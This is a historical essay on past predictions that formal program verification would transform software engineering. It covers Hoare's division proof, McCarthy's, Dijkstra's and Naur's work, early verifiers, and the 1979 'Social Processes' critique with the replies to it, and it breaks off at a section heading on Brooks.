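# The track record of predictions that formal methods would transform software engineering

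## What formal methods are and how to score a forecast about them

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software or hardware and checking it against the specification. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, separate from the program itself. Formal verification means proving, by hand or by machine, that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers.

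Since the early 1960s, computer scientists have made bold forecasts about formal methods. Some expected proof to replace debugging. Others warned that large software would fail without proof, and a few critics argued that nobody would ever verify a real system. In 2025 and 2026, some people predicted that AI would make verification ordinary practice. Judging these forecasts requires some understanding of what a proof about a program establishes, and a five-line program is enough to show most of it.

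### Testing and proving

Programmers mostly gain confidence in a program by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) showed how few cases testing can cover, using the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed every one of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal errors but can never show that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points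 out an exception, which is that trying every input amounts to a proof when a function has finitely many. This is sometimes practical, since a function of one 8-bit number has only 256 inputs.

A proof starts from the text of the program instead of from sample runs. Alan Turing described the idea in a 1949 talk, comparing it to checking a long addition. If the person who did the sum wrote down the total of each column, a checker can verify the columns one at a time instead of checking the whole sum in one sitting. Turing wanted programmers to attach definite assertions to their programs so that a checker could verify each one separately. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea from Turing to Robert Floyd, who attached logical formulas to the arrows of flowcharts in 1967, and then to Tony Hoare, who made it work on ordinary program text in 1969.

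### Hoare's division program

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation now written {P} S {Q} and called a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All four variables are nonnegative integers.

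```
r := x;
q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;
    q := 1 + q
```

The precondition is "true", meaning that x and y can have any values. The postcondition is that x = q·y + r and r < y. Here is the program dividing 17 by 5.

| Passes through the loop | r | q | q·y + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 0·5 + 17 = 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1·5 + 12 = 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2·5 + 7 = 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3·5 + 2 = 17 |

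After the third pass the loop test 5 ≤ 2 fails and the program stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2. This run is evidence only about the inputs 17 and 5, but the last column never changes. The formula x = q·y + r is a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the loop test. It can be false in the middle of a pass. For example, after the first subtraction r is 12 while q is still 0. The proof shows in three steps that the formula is invariant for all x and y.

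1. At the start r equals x and q equals 0, so the formula reads x = 0·y + x, which is true.
2. Suppose the formula holds and y ≤ r, so that the program makes another pass. The pass replaces r by r − y and q by 1 + q. The new total is (1 + q)·y + (r − y), which simplifies to q·y + r, which is still x. The condition y ≤ r matters here because the variables cannot go below zero.
3. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, that is, when r < y. The invariant still holds at that moment, and the two facts together are the postcondition.

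None of these steps uses the numbers 17 or 5. Hoare's formal version has twelve lines, each either a fact of arithmetic or the result of applying one of his rules, and he called it "excessively tedious". Writing out those lines is mechanical, but finding the invariant takes invention. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) describes finding it as essential to the proof.

If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing, r stays at 17, the test 0 ≤ 17 keeps succeeding, and the program never stops. The proof is still correct, because the invariant holds on every pass (17 = q·0 + 17) and the triple covers only runs that finish. Hoare himself pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program stops, so they establish only what computer scientists call partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program finishes.

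In Apt and Olderog's repair, the precondition becomes x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the invariant gains the clauses r ≥ 0 and y > 0, and the prover identifies a quantity, here r, that shrinks on every pass and can never fall below zero. Floyd's version of the same program, two years before Hoare's, already assumed that y was positive. Proving that a program stops is harder in general, because no algorithm can decide this for every program. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) gives this as the reason for having the more lenient notion of partial correctness. A program that loops for ever on every input satisfies every partial-correctness triple.

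The specification can also be wrong. Suppose its writer forgets the clause r < y and asks only for x = q·y + r. Then the first two lines of the program, which set r to x and q to 0, satisfy it on their own. Dividing 17 by 5 now gives quotient 0 and remainder 17, and 17 = 0·5 + 17. This program is useless but provably correct. Its proof is the fifth line of Hoare's, which establishes that the invariant holds before the loop begins. The program also stops for every input, including y = 0, so a proof of total correctness would not expose the problem.

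Even the full postcondition allows the program to change x and y. A program that sets x to 0, y to 1, q to 0 and r to 0 ends with r < y and x = q·y + r without doing any division. A careful specification therefore refers to the starting values of x and y. Hoare described his formula as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness, and much of the later argument about formal methods concerns the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions.

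### How machines help

Once somebody has supplied the invariant, a program can derive from the annotated text exactly which formulas of pure logic remain to be proved. These formulas are called verification conditions. Step 2 above, for example, becomes: if x = q·y + r and y ≤ r, then x = (1 + q)·y + (r − y). This formula contains no loops or assignments. Leroy credits Floyd with formalising verification conditions, and Floyd already saw that a programmer might only have to annotate the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, leaving the rest to a machine.

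One way to check a verification condition is to look for a counterexample with a solver, a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. SAT solvers handle formulas built from true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers also handle numbers, arrays and other data. Here a counterexample would be four numbers for which the premises of step 2 hold and the conclusion fails. If the solver establishes that no such numbers exist, the condition is proved. Solvers can also stop without an answer or run out of time, since no algorithm can settle every question about multiplying unknown whole numbers.

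For harder proofs, people use a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. They write the proof in it, often with automated help, and the software checks every step. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) restricts the term "proof assistant" to tools whose proofs a small program, called the kernel, can check. People can then search for a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. The kernel can be very small. One group that set out to build a minimal checker for proofs about machine code needed fewer than 2,700 lines.

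Model checking avoids invariants by searching all the states of a system, or of a simplified model of it, for a violation of a stated property. If the four variables of the division program hold eight bits each, they have 2^32 possible combinations of values, about 4.3 billion, which a machine can handle. For x = 17 and y = 0, with q wrapping round from 255 to 0, after 256 passes the program returns to an earlier state. It must therefore loop for ever, and the tool can show that run to the programmer. The method's weakness is that each additional bit of memory can double the number of states.

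### What a proof covers

With all these tools, people must trust the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware and the assumptions. These make up the trusted base, and a proof means what it seems to only if all of them are right. Hoare identified most of these parts in 1969. His proofs held only if the programming language's implementation obeyed his axioms, and he chose axioms of arithmetic that also hold on machines with a largest number, whether a machine that exceeds it halts, stays at that number or wraps round to zero.

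Ringer and colleagues, following earlier work, sort the trusted parts of a verified system into the mathematical models of its components, such as the processor; the components nobody has modeled, often the operating system; and the tools that check the proofs. For these tools, *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), which concerns the foundations of Coq, separates trust in a proof assistant's logic from trust in the code that implements it. Research can reduce both, but people must still trust the specification. A computer can check that a proof obeys the rules of a logic, as it can for the two-line division program, but only a person can judge whether the theorem expresses what its readers wanted.

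Proofs also differ in how much they prove. Narrow properties are limited guarantees that a tool can check automatically, such as that the program never divides by zero or never reads memory that does not belong to it. The programmer need not write a specification for them, because the property is the same for every program. Full functional correctness is proof that a program does everything its specification says. Some proofs fall in between and cover a few chosen properties, such as that a railway signalling program never gives two trains the same stretch of track. For the division program, "r never drops below zero" is a narrow property, and the repaired total-correctness triple is close to full functional correctness. Narrow properties and full correctness take such different amounts of effort to prove that a claim about "verified software" is not very informative unless it names the property.

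### Four meanings of "transform"

In *40 Years of Formal Methods* (2014), Dines Bjørner and Klaus Havelund, who had both spent much of their careers in the field, asked whether formal methods had become an established part of the software industry and answered "basically no". A footnote excludes static analysis tools, which examine program text for certain kinds of error without running the program. Bjørner and Havelund considered these tools a success and noted that industry had widely adopted them, but left them out because they cannot check that a program meets its functional requirements. Someone who counts tools that check only narrow properties as formal methods could answer yes from the same facts.

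How we score a forecast that formal methods will "transform" software engineering also depends on what "transform" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

- Proof replaces most testing. This is the most demanding, and the evidence for it would be a large fall in the effort that ordinary projects spend on tests.
- Most new software carries some machine-checked guarantee, which may be quite narrow. The evidence would be the share of new code that such tools check.
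- Proof becomes standard in certain sectors, such as railways or aircraft, while the rest of the industry carries on without it.
- The ideas change how people program. Programmers write down preconditions, or choose languages that rule out some errors, and may never prove a theorem.

Any of these could come true without the others, and some are harder to check. For the sector meaning, *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems* describes the need for formal methods in designing safety-critical systems as widely recognised, and ter Beek et al. (2024) present successful applications in railways, in other transport and outside safety-critical work. These successes show that formal methods can be used in a sector, but not what share of its projects use them, and "standard" is a claim about that share. The last meaning is the easiest to satisfy, since almost any good programming habit can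 be traced in some way to the theory, and a forecaster who adopts it afterwards has usually changed the claim. It is fairest to judge a forecast by the meaning the forecaster had in mind at the time.

### Scoring a forecast

Five questions do most of the work.

1. What did the forecaster claim? The answer should name one of the meanings above, and the kind of property people would prove.
2. By when? A forecast with no date can never be wrong, only late. It still earns a score of a weaker sort, from how long the world has gone without the predicted change.
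3. On what condition? "If better tools arrive" makes a forecast conditional. Where the condition never came about, the forecast is untested, unless its author plainly expected the condition to be met.
4. By what argument? People are sometimes right for bad reasons, and a sound argument can lead to a wrong date.
5. What happened, according to evidence from outside the circle of people who made the forecast?

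Hoare predicted in 1969 that the practical advantages of proving programs would "eventually" outweigh the difficulties. He gave a condition and an argument based on cost, but no date.

The forecasts fall into three kinds, and each needs different evidence. An adoption forecast predicts that formal methods will come into general use. Usage figures show whether it came true, and the natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before.

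A collapse forecast is a prediction that software could not grow, or would fail disastrously, without proof. Dijkstra made this plausible with a simple calculation. If each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of about p^N. With p at 99 per cent and a thousand components, that is roughly one chance in 23,000. The formula assumes that errors in different components are independent and that a program is incorrect if any part of it is. To predict collapse from this, a forecaster must also assume that an incorrect program is useless and that only proof can raise p far enough. People use large programs every day that were written without proof, which is evidence against at least one of those last two assumptions.

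An impossibility forecast is a claim that program verification cannot work for real systems. One verified system of realistic size refutes the literal claim. Most critics meant only that proof would cost too much or that a finished proof would give nobody a good reason for confidence. Scoring those claims requires cost figures and a record of the errors later found in verified programs.

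## 1961–1981: the promise that proof would replace debugging

### McCarthy's proposal

In the early 1960s John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who designed the programming language Lisp, proposed that instead of debugging their programs, programmers should prove that the programs met their specifications and have a computer check the proofs. By his own account he first stated this goal in *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation*, a paper he gave at a conference in May 1961. The next year, in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, he wrote that it "should be possible almost to eliminate debugging".

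McCarthy expected programmers to keep looking for mistakes. *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), a draft that restates the 1962 argument, describes a programmer who, when a proof fails, looks for the fault in the proof or the program, fixes it and tries again. This debugging ends when the proof is complete, whereas a tester can always try another input. McCarthy compared testing a program to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers into it.

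His early papers also contained a method of proof, which he called recursion induction. It applies to functions whose definitions refer to themselves, such as this one:

g(n, s) = if n = 0 then s else g(n − 1, n × s)

The claim is that g(n, s) equals n! × s, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 3 and s = 1, the computation goes through g(3, 1), g(2, 3), g(1, 6) and g(0, 6) and returns 6, which is 3!. The proof for every n replaces g with the formula n! × s on both sides of the definition. If n is 0, both sides equal s. Otherwise the right-hand side becomes (n − 1)! × (n × s), which equals n! × s. So the formula satisfies the same equation as g, and by McCarthy's rule the two agree wherever the computation finishes. McCarthy had to assume that it does finish, and he admitted this gap in his theory.

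He thought machine checking would make formal proofs bearable to write. A computer will do more work on each step than a person is willing to do, so the steps can be bigger. He was not much worried by Gödel's theorem of 1931, which implies that some true statements in any such theory have no proof. He expected those to be sweeping statements, such as that the theory itself is consistent, not the kind people need to show that a compiler works.

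### Five reasons and four obstacles

In July 1970 McCarthy asked NASA for $33,500 to fund the first year of a three-year project. His *Proposal for Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1970) had the slightly smaller goal of replacing "much debugging" and gave five reasons for expecting useful results.

1. A program is a mathematical object, so whether it meets its specification is often a purely mathematical question.
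2. Given a good notation, a specification is usually much shorter and clearer than the program. Some partial specifications are especially easy to state, for example that the program never gets stuck in a loop or uses storage that does not belong to it.
3. The informal arguments in a programmer's mind are "never deep", so a suitable language should make them easy to express formally.
4. For the same reason, writing a program to check these proofs should present no difficulties of principle.
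5. Users will have much more confidence in a proved program than in one that somebody has merely tested.

McCarthy hoped that customers would one day refuse to pay for any program that lacked such a proof.

He conceded four obstacles. Nobody had a convenient notation for specifications. Logicians had designed their formal languages for proving theorems about logic, and these were awkward for anything else. Programmers would need an interactive system that checked each step of their reasoning as soon as possible. Perhaps most important, much work remained on the axioms and rules of inference.

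The proposal also ruled out any general method of finding proofs. McCarthy's example was a program that adds four integers correctly unless they are a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, in which case it returns 0. The program always adds correctly only if the theorem is true, which nobody knew in 1970 and testing could not have settled. (Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the program is correct.) But McCarthy thought that most errors in ordinary programs were oversights, which programmers understand once somebody points them out. He concluded that the remaining problem was to write down easy reasoning in a form that a machine could check.

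He was right about proof checkers. He had written one by 1965, and others soon followed. The claim that a programmer's reasoning is never deep has held up much less well. Shallow reasoning can be very long, as Hoare's twelve-line proof of a five-line division program suggests. A programmer who has overlooked a case also has no argument about it, so somebody must invent one before anybody can formalise it.

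McCarthy himself later noticed another difficulty. In a draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), he wrote that for some kinds of Lisp program a checkable proof was no harder to write than the program, but that other proofs were very hard to construct and looked quite different from mathematicians' arguments. He thought this was because an informal argument often convinces the reader that a proof exists without supplying it, and nobody knew how to formalise this kind of reasoning well enough.

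The claim about short specifications is true of some programs but not others. *Mathematical Theory of Computation and Program Verification* (1975), a text from McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, gives examples of both. A relation between inputs and outputs is enough to specify a program that solves linear equations. The specification of a program that operates an anti-missile system must also include assumptions about radars, missiles and aerodynamics. Even the correctness of a stock-control program depends on how the people in the warehouse behave.

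McCarthy's five reasons explain why proofs should be possible and why customers would like them, but they don't include a comparison of the cost of a proof with the cost of the debugging it would replace. Customers will refuse unproved programs only if they can get proved ones at a price they are willing to pay. McCarthy's forecast had no date, so it cannot fail outright, but more than half a century later people still routinely buy unproved software. By 1989 he expected only that many contracts would one day require computer-aided verification of at least some of the specifications. He rejected the suggestion that he should give up after almost 30 years, replying that plenty of scientific and engineering problems had taken much longer.

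### What Floyd and Hoare added

Recursion induction suited Lisp better than it suited ordinary programs made of assignments and jumps. McCarthy had extended it to such programs, but he acknowledged in 1970 that Floyd's method was more intuitive for them. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd attached a proposition to every connection in a flowchart, which should be true whenever control passes along that connection. He gave a rule for each kind of command that turns the propositions before and after the command into a verification condition. If every condition holds and the entrance proposition is true when the program starts, each later proposition is true when control reaches it.

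Floyd's rule for assignments works forwards. In the division program, suppose that x = q·y + r holds before the command r := r − y, and let r₀ be the old value of r. Afterwards r = r₀ − y and x = q·y + r₀, and eliminating r₀ gives x = (1 + q)·y + r. This derivation takes no ingenuity, so Floyd could leave most of the propositions to a machine.

Floyd also dealt with termination, the gap in McCarthy's theory, using a shrinking quantity like r in the division program. The quantity could be a single number or a list of numbers. Lists are compared at the first place where they differ, so (2, 900) counts as smaller than (3, 1). This handles nested loops, because the inner count can start again from a high value as long as the outer count has dropped.

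Two years later Hoare replaced the flowcharts with rules that apply directly to program text. His rule for assignments works backwards. For a statement to be true after r := r − y, the same statement with r − y written in place of r must be true before the assignment. So to end with x = (1 + q)·y + r, the program must start with x = (1 + q)·y + (r − y), which simplifies to x = q·y + r. This matches Floyd's result but doesn't need the extra name r₀. Hoare's rule for loops generalizes the invariant argument used on the division program.

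These rules let the proof of a large program follow the program's structure. A triple proved for a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls the subroutine. Programmers can also replace the subroutine with another that satisfies the same triple, without redoing the rest of the proof.

Hoare was more cautious than McCarthy about adoption. He wrote that proofs for nontrivial programs "will not become widespread until considerably more powerful proof techniques become available", and that they would not be easy even then. For the time being, proving programs would be difficult even for very good programmers and might work only for quite simple designs. "Reliability can be purchased only at the price of simplicity," he wrote. His rules did not yet cover arrays, records, files, subroutines, recursion or parallel execution. He expected no great difficulty in adding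 these if the language stayed simple, but he expected real trouble with jumps and pointers.

Hoare's long-run optimism came from the cost of errors. Testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, and with a realistic price for machine time, removing errors accounted for two thirds of the cost or more. Errors that users found later could cost more still, and in a spacecraft or an aeroplane the cost was almost incalculable. His argument assumes that there is no cheaper way to reduce or tolerate errors, and in the 1990s he concluded that software had become reliable without much proof. His forecast holds up well for the 1970s, however, because he made it conditional on more powerful proof techniques, and neither those techniques nor widespread proof arrived in that decade.

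### Dijkstra's forecast for the 1970s

Unlike McCarthy and Hoare, Dijkstra gave a date. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he said that well before the end of the 1970s programmers could be building the kinds of systems that were then straining their ability, with a few percent of the man-years, and that these systems would be "virtually free of bugs". He presented this as one of several possible futures and said only "I think it might" about whether it was technically feasible. But his forecast is the easiest of the period to check because it specified a deadline, a saving in labor and a standard of quality.

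Dijkstra thought that software would become cheaper as it became more reliable, because programmers who introduced fewer bugs would waste less time removing them. Hoare's figures suggest that this saving alone could not have cut costs to three percent of their former level. If removing errors takes two thirds of the cost of a project, eliminating that work entirely would still leave a third.

Dijkstra named three conditions for his revolution. The first was that the world should recognise the need for it, and he correctly judged that it did. People had talked openly about a software crisis since a conference on software engineering at Garmisch in October 1968.

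The forecast also depended on a strong enough economic need. Software for a system then cost about as much as the hardware, and manufacturers expected hardware prices to fall by a factor of ten in the next decade. Dijkstra argued that society would not accept software that stayed as expensive as before, so programmers would have to become ten times as effective. Hardware did get cheaper. Wegner (1976), a survey of programming language history, described how falling hardware costs and more complex projects had together created a "complexity barrier" in software development. But the need for cheaper software did not provide a way to make it, and customers came to accept software as the expensive part. Even a tenfold gain in effectiveness would have cut the cost only to ten percent of what it had been, still well short of the forecast.

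The third condition was technical feasibility, for which Dijkstra gave six arguments.

1. If programmers confine themselves to programs that are "intellectually manageable", the alternatives they choose between become much easier to deal with.
2. The same restriction greatly reduces the number of possible solutions to consider.
3. Programmers should develop a program and its proof together. If they ask first what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program to fit it, the proof guides the design.
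4. With good abstraction, the effort of writing a program need only grow in proportion to its length. Some people believed that it grew with the square of the length, so that a program ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort instead of ten.
5. Programming languages influence how programmers think, so modest and systematic languages would help them to think better.
6. The problems that people can solve satisfactorily have solutions that divide neatly into a hierarchy of parts, and programmers who looked for such solutions would often find them.

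The advice about languages and structure was influential. In 1976 Wegner listed Pascal, Clu, Alphard, Modula and Euclid as products of the new concern with method, and he reported attempts to design languages that would make programs verifiable. So if "transform" means changing how people program, Dijkstra did well.

His support for the other arguments was weaker. He believed in the power of abstraction because he had looked for a reason why it must fail and had not found one. He admitted that evidence for his point about hierarchy was hard to collect. People could at least try using proof to guide design, but Peter Naur's experience, described below, was discouraging. Above all, the six arguments give reasons to expect some improvement, but none supports the forecast that costs would fall to a few percent of what they had been.

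Dijkstra partly undercut his own forecast by warning that programming would remain very difficult, because better methods would free programmers to attack problems that were then beyond them. He thought the software crisis had a similar cause, in that people's ambitions had grown as fast as their machines. If so, better methods might lead to bigger systems rather than cheaper ones.

By the deadline, the forecast had failed on both cost and bugs. According to the Stanford text of 1975, the largest part of a program's cost often still came between its first complete version and the point where its remaining errors no longer mattered much. Dijkstra had expected opposition from universities and from users who would not rewrite their old programs. But he had also credited the new method with more than anyone had yet shown it could do, and that is enough to explain why costs did not fall by 97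 percent, even without opposition.

### Naur's text formatter

McCarthy wanted computers to check proofs. Dijkstra wanted every loop to come with an invariant and a proof that it stops, but he saw no evidence that anybody could build the automatic theorem prover needed to enforce such rules. He left them to the programmer's discipline, so his approach depended on how reliable human proofs are.

The best-known test came from Naur, a Danish computer scientist. In 1969 he published a method for constructing programs and illustrated it with a program of about 25 lines and an informal proof that it was correct. The program takes a text whose words are separated by blanks or line breaks and rearranges it into lines. It must break lines only between words and fit as many words as possible on each line without exceeding a fixed length.

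Naur's program collects the letters of a word until it reaches a blank or a line break. It then prints the word, preceded by a blank if the word fits on the current line and by a line break if it does not. It repeats this until it reaches a word too long for any line, then raises an alarm and stops.

Burt Leavenworth reviewed the paper in 1970 and noticed that the program prints a separator before the first word, so the output normally begins with an unwanted blank. Ralph London, an American researcher who had proved several published programs correct, found three more errors in 1971. One was that the program never stops unless the text contains a word that is too long. London published a corrected version with a formal proof. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart reported three errors that London had missed, which brought the total to seven. One was that the program does not print the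 last word unless a blank or a line break follows it.

These mistakes were oversights about edge cases, the kind McCarthy had in mind, and the proof did not catch them. Somebody who forgets the end of the text while writing a loop can easily forget it again while proving the loop correct. Running the program on a short ordinary sentence would have revealed the stray blank, the missing last word and the failure to stop. A machine-checked proof would have closed the gaps in Naur's reasoning, but it would not necessarily have caught all the errors. A proof of partial correctness would have missed the failure to stop, and a checker would not detect the missing last word if the specification did not require it.

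In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart proved a theorem about when tests can establish that a program has no errors. A way of choosing tests is reliable if the sets of tests it allows either all succeed or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those sets reveals it. If a way of choosing tests is both reliable and valid, one successful set shows that the program has no errors, because an error would make some allowed set fail, and then all of them would fail. The theorem is an exception to Dijkstra's rule that testing can never show the absence of bugs. But using it requires showing that a way of choosing tests is reliable, which again takes reasoning about the program.

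### The first verifiers

James King wrote the first program that tried to verify other programs for his 1969 doctoral thesis at Carnegie-Mellon University. It carried out Floyd's plan of trying to prove that an annotated program does what it should. Carnegie-Mellon University's *Research in Information Processing and Computer Science* (1970), a report to the military agency that paid for the work, conceded that King's verifier handled only a simple language but called its techniques "applicable to real languages". The language was so simple that adding functions would be a major next step.

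Progress toward real languages followed. In *Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation*, McCarthy (1973) reported to NASA on work done during its contract. Shigeru Igarashi, London and David Luckham had written a program that took Pascal programs with assertions attached to their loops, used Hoare's rules to generate the verification conditions, and passed these to a theorem prover. It accepted a subset of Pascal large enough for published sorting and searching algorithms and a simple compiler. McCarthy wrote that serious attempts to apply the theory to "real" programs were beginning. He also listed seven continuing projects, which he described as largely unfinished.

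NASA's money helped support work on LCF, a program that Robin Milner had written at Stanford for carrying out proofs in a logic of computable functions. McCarthy could not have known then how important LCF would become. Modern proof assistants, including Isabelle, descend from it. The contract was therefore a good long-term investment in tools, but it did not bring proof "to the point of practical application", as the proposal had promised it would.

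Throughout the 1970s, generating verification conditions was the easy part. Davis and Schwartz (1977) called it straightforward and expected proving the conditions to take the most labour. Researchers tried to improve their theorem provers by building in specific knowledge. Deutsch (1973), in *An Interactive Program Verifier*, described a system with extensive built-in knowledge of integers and arrays of integers that could prove some nontrivial programs automatically. But *Constructive Methods in Program Verification* (1976), a report from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, observed that the provers in existing systems "tend to flounder on large or complex programs".

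One response was to keep a person involved. *Stanford PASCAL Verifier User Manual* (Luckham, German and colleagues, 1979) described its system as interactive. The system automated much of the work of proving that a program agreed with its documentation, or else pinpointed where the two disagreed. Finding a disagreement is useful even without a completed proof, though it is a more modest service than replacing debugging. The programs remained small. A thesis that drew on the Stanford verifier discussed in detail the verification of a four-page example.

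The Stanford researchers had made a narrower forecast in 1975. They thought it should already be possible to make proof a practical tool for programs that can be adequately specified by a relation between inputs and outputs, such as numerical routines, given a new or tidied-up programming language. They had no plans to verify programs in COBOL or Fortran, which much of industry was using, and instead expected a system built around Pascal or its descendants to replace the older languages gradually. Even where proof was practical, users would have to rewrite their programs in a new language to benefit. The plan therefore depended on the owners of old programs, whom Dijkstra had named as likely opponents of his revolution.

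By July 1981 the field was an established part of computer science, and it had drawn a famous attack in 1979. In a draft dated July 1981, McCarthy complained that purely mathematical considerations now dominated some researchers' thinking and that their interests had become detached from any practical goal. He still thought applied work had reasonable short-term prospects for some kinds of verification. But twenty years after his first paper on the subject, he wrote that neither automatic verification nor interactive verification with computer-checked proofs had come into practical use.

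## 1979–1988: the forecast that program verification was bound to fail

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis presented a first version of their paper at a conference in January 1977. Perlis had already won a Turing Award, while the other two did not yet have tenure. The famous version, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, appeared in May 1979 in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal that practising programmers and managers read as well as researchers. In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that program verification was "bound to fail" and that they could not see how it would affect anyone's confidence in a program. They supported this with five narrower predictions, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

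1. Fully automatic verifiers are "out of the question".
2. Nobody can verify a system that is large and flexible enough to do a real-world task.
3. There is no reason to expect a proof about one program to carry over to another, even if the two differ by a single line.
4. Nobody will read the proofs, so no community will form around them.
5. Specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and they change daily or hourly.

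None of the five forecasts has a date. Most rest on two arguments, one about how people come to believe proofs and one about size.

### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

De Millo and colleagues thought that verifiers had misunderstood the mathematics they wanted to imitate. Mathematicians almost never write formal proofs, and their informal proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Later, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results about the same object in topology. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof only after a third group had reached the American result by another route.

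De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually. Its author explains it to a colleague, then circulates a draft, and referees read it. Other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs, and each successful use adds some confidence. Verifications would get none of this attention, they predicted, because nobody would want to read them. McCarthy had argued that reasoning about programs is never deep and so should be easy to formalise. De Millo and colleagues agreed that it lacks depth but counted this against verification: "Verifications are long and involved but shallow; that's what's wrong with them."

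Naur's text formatter supports both sides of this argument. Readers did study his proof and find the errors, much as mathematicians do, but it took them six years, even though the program was only 25 lines long.

De Millo and colleagues also assumed that human reading is the only good way to catch a mistake in a proof. The only machine they considered was a fully automatic one. They imagined a programmer who feeds in a 300-line program, comes back some hours later and finds a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer could believe this only on faith. They also feared that designers who trusted the message would remove their safeguards, so that any failure would be massive, which they called the Titanic effect. As evidence, they cited Euclid, a language made for verification, whose designers had provided no special means of handling run-time errors because they expected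 every program to be verified.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not address McCarthy's proposal, which Milner had implemented in LCF, to have a program check each step of a proof so that nobody has to read it.

### Why small proofs might not add up

Verifiers answered the complaint about long proofs by arguing that large systems consist of small algorithms. People could therefore prove the algorithms one at a time, they said, in proofs short enough to read, and then combine the results. De Millo and colleagues called this the scaling-up argument and thought it the only appealing defence of verification. They accepted that people would go on proving small algorithms, such as the greatest common divisor algorithm, and would enjoy reading the proofs.

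They denied that production software consists of such algorithms, and argued that verifying algorithms does not scale up to verifying real systems, just as babysitting a sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten. By one estimate, more than half the code in a real system handles user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, whereas the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. Changing one line, or even one bit, can also ruin a program unpredictably.

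De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also objected to specifications. They argued that users' requirements are informal and programs are formal, so someone has to take an informal step from one to the other, and no proof can cover that step. They added that proving a program matches its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently, whereas in practice programmers change each in light of the other.

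### The replies

Dijkstra answered the conference version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He said everybody in the field knew of cases where a proof had dramatically increased confidence in a piece of software. He also said the paper made proofs look unfit for discussion by presenting them as long and ugly, with 66 lines of proof to each line of program, when researchers were constantly exchanging better methods. He agreed that long formal proofs are unconvincing, but thought mathematicians should arrange their arguments to avoid unnecessary formal steps. This is a good answer to the claim that proofs cannot affect anyone's confidence, but a weaker answer to the argument about size, because Dijkstra did not name a verified production system.

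In November 1979, Communications of the ACM printed eleven letters under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, and nine were broadly favourable to the critics of verification. One manager called the paper the first article he had enjoyed since joining the association in 1973. The two defenders of verification were Leslie Lamport, then at the research institute SRI International, and W. D. Maurer of George Washington University.

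Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on some diagrams. He wrote that if software should meet the standard of ordinary mathematical proof, as the paper suggested, the association should require people who publish programs in its journals to convince readers that the programs are correct. The association's new policy on published programs specified the dialect of Fortran and the use of indentation but did not require any such argument.

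Maurer answered the paper point by point. He wrote that people trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and he hoped that people would come to trust verifiers in the same way. To show that people do talk about program proofs, he told of a colleague who could not see why a short sorting program always stops. The program compares the numbers at positions I and I + 1 in a list of 100 numbers. If they are in order, it increases I by 1. If they are not, it swaps them and decreases I by 1, or increases I by 1 if it is already at the start of the list. It stops when I reaches 100.

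A proof of termination needs a quantity that keeps shrinking, and I cannot be that quantity because it goes both up and down. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order, and he hurried back to tell his colleague. The quantity that works is 2U − I + 99. A move forward without a swap lowers it by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, which lowers the quantity by 2, and the move after it raises the quantity by at most 1. The quantity never falls below zero, so the program must stop.

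De Millo and colleagues replied that this proved their point. Maurer could think about a sorting program on the drive home because it was compact and interesting, but he probably wouldn't do the same for the part of a company's accounting package that prints reports. But their reply holds only if people have to check the proofs, because a machine can check a boring proof as easily as an interesting one.

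Their better rejoinder was that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even casual testing, only the testimony of verifiers. This was fair in 1979, when the verified programs were tiny and Naur's proof had missed errors that one short test would have revealed.

### Brooks and the tenfold gain

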